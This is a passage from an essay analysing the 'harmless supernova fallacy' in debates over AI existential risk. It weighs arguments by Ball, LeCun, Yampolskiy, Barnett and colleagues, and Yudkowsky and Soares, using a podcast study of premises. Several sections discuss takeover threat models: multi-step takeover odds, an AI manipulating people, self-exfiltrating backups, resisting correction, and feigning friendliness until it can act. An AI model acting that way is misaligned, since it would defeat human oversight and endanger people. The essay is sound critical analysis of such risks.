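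Other results suggest the tie may not last. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that late in the summer Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Those solutions also suggest that AI can far surpass people in fields other than board games.

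In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the prediction "a great test case". He expects a decisive answer within two years. He thinks that if AI reaches the level of the best humans and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research.

In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent. The best case he gives against this is a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film revenues. This suggests that most of the remaining error is chance. He replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games uncertain, so sport is a poor guide to geopolitics.

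He then estimates how much an ideal forecaster could gain. Suppose a market full of excellent human forecasters gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen. Depending on which past improvement he uses as a guide, the best possible AI would give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent on average. He admits these are rough guesses, but they show that both sides could be partly right, since AI could beat every human forecaster while the future remained hard to predict.

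#### Why persuasion is harder to test

The persuasion prediction concerns only getting people to act against their own interests. Many experiments measure just whether people change their minds, when they have nothing to lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study in which some participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often do that without being persuaded by AI. A fair test would compare AI with skilled human persuaders when the listener stands to lose something that matters, but researchers can't ethically arrange large losses. Fraud might provide better evidence, since fraudsters already try to persuade people to harm themselves. Researchers would still have to separate an AI's skill at persuasion from its ability to contact millions of people cheaply. Its ability to reach so many people could do great harm even if the prediction is correct.

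### What a superintelligence could not do

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues from limits in a different way in his 2026 essay *2023*. He rejects the idea that intelligence stops at the human level and strongly suspects that people will build machines smarter than themselves within a decade. But he doubts that any AI, however smart, could wipe out or enslave humanity.

Ball's main reason is computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes that nobody can predict faster than by letting them run. Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He thinks no intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years without waiting to see. He believes economies and living things are often like this, so an AI would have to learn about them through slow experiments. Much of the world's knowledge is also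 out of an AI's reach. For instance, some of the chipmaker TSMC's knowledge is secret, and some exists only in the way its employees work together.

Part of this argument resembles the mundane form. Ball says that many people worried about AI assume a superintelligence could "do anything", though he grants that most of them are too smart to put it that way. He replies that intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence. But a supernova has neither and is still deadly, so lacking them doesn't show that a superintelligence is safe. An attacker also doesn't usually need the kind of prediction that Ball rules out. For example, someone can flood a valley by damming its river without knowing where every stream will run.

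But Ball also gives a size premise. He argues that taking over the world would involve too many steps that need money, hidden knowledge, or success with unpredictable systems, and that people would oversee many of them. The combination convinces him. He also says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed an AI could master molecular nanotechnology almost overnight, so he clearly cares about how much an AI could do and how fast.

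How reassuring a long chain of steps is depends on the AI's odds at each step. If a takeover needed ten independent steps, an AI with an 80 per cent chance at each would succeed about 11 per cent of the time, and one with a 99 per cent chance at each would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Its odds would be better if it could retry failed steps or choose between several plans, and worse if its first failure alerted people. Ball gives no estimates of this kind, so his premise is the right sort but remains largely unsupported. He limits his conclusion to AI takeover and thinks that people may use AI to cause catastrophes.

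Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, claimed in September 2026 that the AI companies cannot build superintelligence. Like Chollet, he denies that the danger will arise, so he does not commit the harmless supernova fallacy. Critics have to answer his claim with evidence about what the companies can build.

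## When the charge is fair and when it is not

### Straw men and old fallacies

The reader who thought the fallacy didn't deserve a name also suspected it was a new kind of straw man, and asked for quotations from prominent discussions. The suspicion is understandable, because Yudkowsky invented every argument on the Arbital page, including the one that recommends a fireproof suit for a supernova.

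His reply to Chollet on MIRI's site partly answers this, because readers can check whether the label fits the words he quotes. It mostly does, but in the passage about bottlenecks he attacks a conclusion that Chollet hadn't drawn. In the same reply he complains about drivers who say "like Skynet!" when he mentions AI, and adds that on a factual question people should consider the best arguments, not the popular ones. By that standard, finding someone who committed the fallacy isn't enough, because somebody has made almost every bad argument, and refuting a bad argument doesn't refute the better ones.

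The reader was right that most forms of the fallacy reduce to older mistakes. The new name is useful mainly as a reminder to ask "how much?", and people who already ask that don't need it. A speaker accused of a false dichotomy learns that he overlooked an option, but he may not realise that his argument needs a premise about how large the danger is.

### What speakers leave out

A second objection is that people rarely state all their premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) measured this in *Why They Disagree*, using nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include AI researchers. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models independently broke each summary into conclusions and premises, marking each premise as stated or implied, and a third compared their answers and produced the final version.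 Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated 95 per cent of their forecasts but left out about a third of their causal claims. Premises about size are often causal claims, such as that adding safeguards step by step will keep a system under control. The summaries may have omitted some premises that guests stated, so the true share of incomplete arguments could be lower. The models also filled gaps by assuming that each speaker was coherent, so the study can't show how many speakers had a premise in mind and how many had made a mistake.

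If most arguments are incomplete, most will be invalid as stated. It would therefore be unfair to call every argument that fails the first part of the substitution test a fallacy, but the failure is a reason to ask for the missing premise.

#### How common are the six forms?

The study includes 87 optimistic conclusions about the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. The models grouped the reasoning behind them into 38 mechanisms. The most common, given by ten speakers, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Eight speakers said the real risk is people misusing AI. Five said AI lacks the drive to dominate that evolution gave humans, and five said superintelligence would protect people from other threats. None of these arguments is one of Yudkowsky's six forms.

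On a generous reading, ten of the other mechanisms resemble one. The classification in this table is a judgement, but the counts come from the study.

| Form | Mechanisms that resemble it | Chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | AI needs infrastructure that takes years to build; the Earth has too little energy and material for a runaway AI; bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion | 4 |
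| Continuous | Developers add safeguards at each stage; growth is exponential without a sudden leap, and competition stops anyone from pulling far ahead | 3 |
| Varying | Even if civilisation collapsed, some people would survive, while an AI that depended on them would not | 1 |
| Mundane | Science fiction taught people to fear robots; AI is not like nuclear weapons | 3 |
| Precedented | Societies already manage other powerful agents; humanity has survived earlier threats | 7 |
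| Undefinable | None | 0 |

These ten mechanisms account for 18 of the 101 chains in the optimists' catalogue. Several of them include a premise about size, such as the claim that the Earth has too little energy for a runaway AI, which may be right or wrong. The argument from survival is more suspect, because any species about to meet its first supernova has survived everything before it.

The argument about evolved drives isn't one of the six forms, but it does badly on the substitution test. A supernova doesn't want to dominate anyone, but it would still kill everyone on a nearby planet. The missing premise is that AI could do great harm only if it wanted power for its own sake. People who worry about AI usually deny this, because they expect AI to harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Yudkowsky's definition is broad enough to cover this argument, so his list is incomplete.

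### LeCun's argument with its gaps filled

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the optimists in the study. He concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first, then smarter ones, adding guardrails as they go. He says countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.

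The models marked every premise in his argument as stated. But they also compared him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently, and this comparison reveals what is missing. A fuller version of LeCun's argument would be:

1. AI will improve gradually, and developers will add guardrails at each stage.
2. Each stage will last long enough for developers to find and fix what goes wrong, and their fixes will still work at the next stage.
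3. Countermeasures have followed earlier breakthroughs.
4. No AI failure will do so much damage before a countermeasure arrives that people cannot recover.
5. People can therefore manage the catastrophic risks of AI.

The second and fourth lines are the premises about size. Yampolskiy denies the fourth, arguing that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with existential risks.

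LeCun does offer some support for both. He points out that engineers made turbojets safe by refining them over decades. This is a good example of gradual improvement, but a failed jet engine endangers one aircraft, so it is weak evidence that people could recover from the worst AI failures. He also expects good AIs to help fight rogue ones, and personal AI assistants to block manipulation by AIs no smarter than they are. The assumption that the manipulating AIs are no smarter than the assistants is a real size premise, but it covers only one kind of attack.

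A critic who quoted only LeCun's remark about gradual progress could accuse him of the continuous form of the fallacy. That would be unfair to his argument as a whole, but LeCun still needs a reason to expect each stage to last long enough. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which makes this harder to assume.

#### Three other sceptical arguments

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments from the popular media. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. This is a claim about attention, so it can be true however dangerous AI is. The paper finds little evidence for it, partly because politicians have kept passing laws about current problems such as deepfakes.

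The second argument is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and malice. Since people should reduce these failings anyway, the argument goes, there is little need to study AI takeover. This argument doesn't commit the fallacy, because its premise doesn't hold for a supernova, which can threaten humanity without any human failing. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the premise is true but useless. They add that people may have to study takeover to learn which failings matter most.

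The third is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". This argument also passes the test, since nobody can choose whether a star explodes. But it assumes that people would recognise a dangerous AI before finishing it and would cooperate to stop it. The paper casts doubt on both, noting that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that campaigners called for in 2023. This is evidence against easy cooperation, though companies might respond differently to a specific danger.

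The paper is less convincing about what people could do after building a superintelligence. It argues that the AI could manipulate people, break into military networks and make backups of itself, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than humans at nearly everything. But an AI could be far more persuasive than any human and still fail to get a guard to open a door. This argument for danger, too, needs a premise that the AI's abilities would be great enough to do these things.

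### The fallacy fork

Some philosophers doubt that labels for fallacies are useful. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) describe a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. Hardly anyone commits a fallacy that is strictly defined, but a definition loose enough to cover what people really say also covers reasonable arguments.

Their example is the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first. Almost nobody reasons that crudely. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom has good reason to suspect the mushroom, because some mushrooms are poisonous and poison causes nausea. The suspicion would be weaker if the person were prone to airsickness and on a plane. Both arguments have the same form, but their strength depends on background facts.

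The same dilemma applies to the precedented form. The strict version is that because people controlled one dangerous thing, they are certain to control another, however different. Few people believe that. The looser version is that people have made many dangerous technologies safer, so they will probably do the same with AI. This is reasonable, because past cases are evidence.

How much evidence past technologies provide about AI depends on how similar they are to it. Suppose people had managed all of 20 earlier technologies. Laplace's rule of succession would then give a probability of 21/22, or about 95 per cent, that they will manage the next one. This treats AI as a typical new technology, which is the point in dispute. Even if we accept that, a nearly 5 per cent chance of failure would be alarming if failure meant extinction. The record also can't include a technology that wiped people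 out, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

Probability also shows which forms the fork leaves intact. By Bayes' theorem, a premise changes the odds that something is safe by the factor

P(premise | safe) / P(premise | dangerous).

"AI's power is finite" and "AI can't break the laws of physics" would be true whether AI were safe or dangerous, so the factor for each is 1 and the odds stay the same. These premises are no evidence even for the weaker claim that AI is probably safe. A good record of controlling similar technologies can be evidence. If we judged such a record twice as likely in a world where AI is manageable as in one where it isn't, it would turn even odds into two to one. It is fair to call the bounded and mundane forms fallacies when people use these premises alone, though the podcast study suggests that people seldom do. With the precedented form, it is usually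 better to argue about how much the precedents count than to call the argument a fallacy.

Boudry and colleagues would drop the word "fallacy" and instead ask which further conditions would make an argument work, as one does in the later steps of the substitution test. Steven Novella, a neurologist and campaigner against pseudoscience, disagreed in a 2017 post on a New England Skeptical Society blog. He accepted that the fork exists but not that it makes the concept of a fallacy useless in practice.

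Boudry's experience as a teacher supports at least part of his case. In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, he recalls asking students to look for fallacies in newspapers and political debates. The students began to see fallacies everywhere and stopped engaging with the arguments, and most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. The supernova label is easy to misuse in the same way because it is memorable and makes the other side look silly.

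### Does the comparison assume that AI is dangerous?

Everyone knows that supernovas kill, but people disagree about whether AI could do anything comparable. A critic might therefore say that anyone who makes the comparison is assuming what they are supposed to prove.

This misdescribes the test. If someone argues that a bird must be able to fly because it has wings, we can refute the argument by mentioning penguins, without claiming that the bird is a penguin. The supernova is the same kind of counterexample. It has to be something everyone agrees is deadly, because a disputed counterexample would only start a second dispute.

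The objection is fairer as a description of how people react to the label. Someone who hears AI mentioned alongside exploding stars may become more afraid without learning anything about AI. A duller example, such as a flood, avoids this problem and refutes the same arguments, since a flood is also finite, rises continuously, varies from place to place, obeys the laws of physics, has precedents and has no exact boundary. It also reminds people that some floods are manageable and that the height of the water matters.

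The comparison also can't provide evidence that AI is dangerous. Astronomers can calculate what a nearby supernova would do from its energy and distance, but nobody has a similar formula for AI.

### The opposite error

People who notice bad arguments that AI is safe can make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI must be dangerous. Refuting an argument that never had any weight doesn't change how likely the danger is. On MIRI's site, Yudkowsky warns against accepting bad arguments for true conclusions, and wants people to add up "all the valid support, and only the valid support". This also applies to people who share his fears.

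Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky hasn't made the positive case for danger. They have an interest in the question, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained with anything like present methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. They say the book contains many parables and hardly any experiments. They don't ask for proof from an existing superintelligence, but they think a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

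Barnett and colleagues' best example is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence of safety because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The reply is that one could use the same reasoning to suspect a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies of trying to poison everyone. But we trust the co-worker partly because we know from long experience that poisoners are rare, and we have no such experience with AIs more powerful than us. If a friendly AI and one waiting for its chance would behave identically today, their behaviour is no evidence for either side. The premise that AI's power is finite fails for the same reason, since it is true whether AI is safe or dangerous.

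A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is much more capable, so people must rely partly on theory. This is reasonable, but untested theories rarely justify the near-certainty in the book's title. People can check Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, which makes it easier to trust or reject.

Even if the complaint is right, it doesn't show that AI is safe. Barnett and colleagues rely for that on arguments that resemble the precedented and continuous forms of the fallacy. They point out that repeated testing and correction made cars, planes and electricity much safer. They also place Microsoft on a continuum between powerless agents and agents that could easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through this middle range too, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

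The argument needs the same premise about size as LeCun's, that the middle range lasts long enough and that fixes made there keep working. The essay's best evidence is that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect fixes to fail once an AI is strong enough to resist correction and win, and none of those models was that strong. The essay also compares AI with genetically engineering people to be smarter, but that would give society a generation to study each improvement, while AI companies release new models every few months.

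Running the test in reverse can expose weak arguments for danger. Yampolskiy says that formal verification, the use of mathematics to check software, can never make people completely certain that an AI is safe. People can't be completely certain that a candle is safe either, so this point alone doesn't show that AI is dangerous. His argument also needs the premises that AI will modify itself and that people won't get a second chance, and the debate should be about those.

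### Practical rules

Anyone thinking of making the charge should run the whole substitution test first, and then follow three rules:

- Check that the speaker is arguing that the danger is harmless or manageable, and not that it will never arise.
- Ask for the missing premise before using the label. "How long will developers have to fix each problem?" is more useful to LeCun than "That's the harmless supernova fallacy."
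- If the premise is real evidence, as precedents often are, argue about its strength.

Someone facing the charge has several good replies:

- If the premise is false of a supernova, point this out.
- Otherwise, state the size premise, preferably with a number or a date, and say what evidence would change your mind.
- Give up a sentence that can't be repaired. LeCun could drop his appeal to history and still argue that defensive AIs will be as smart as attacking ones.
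- If the critic also claims that AI is dangerous, ask how large the danger is and how they know.
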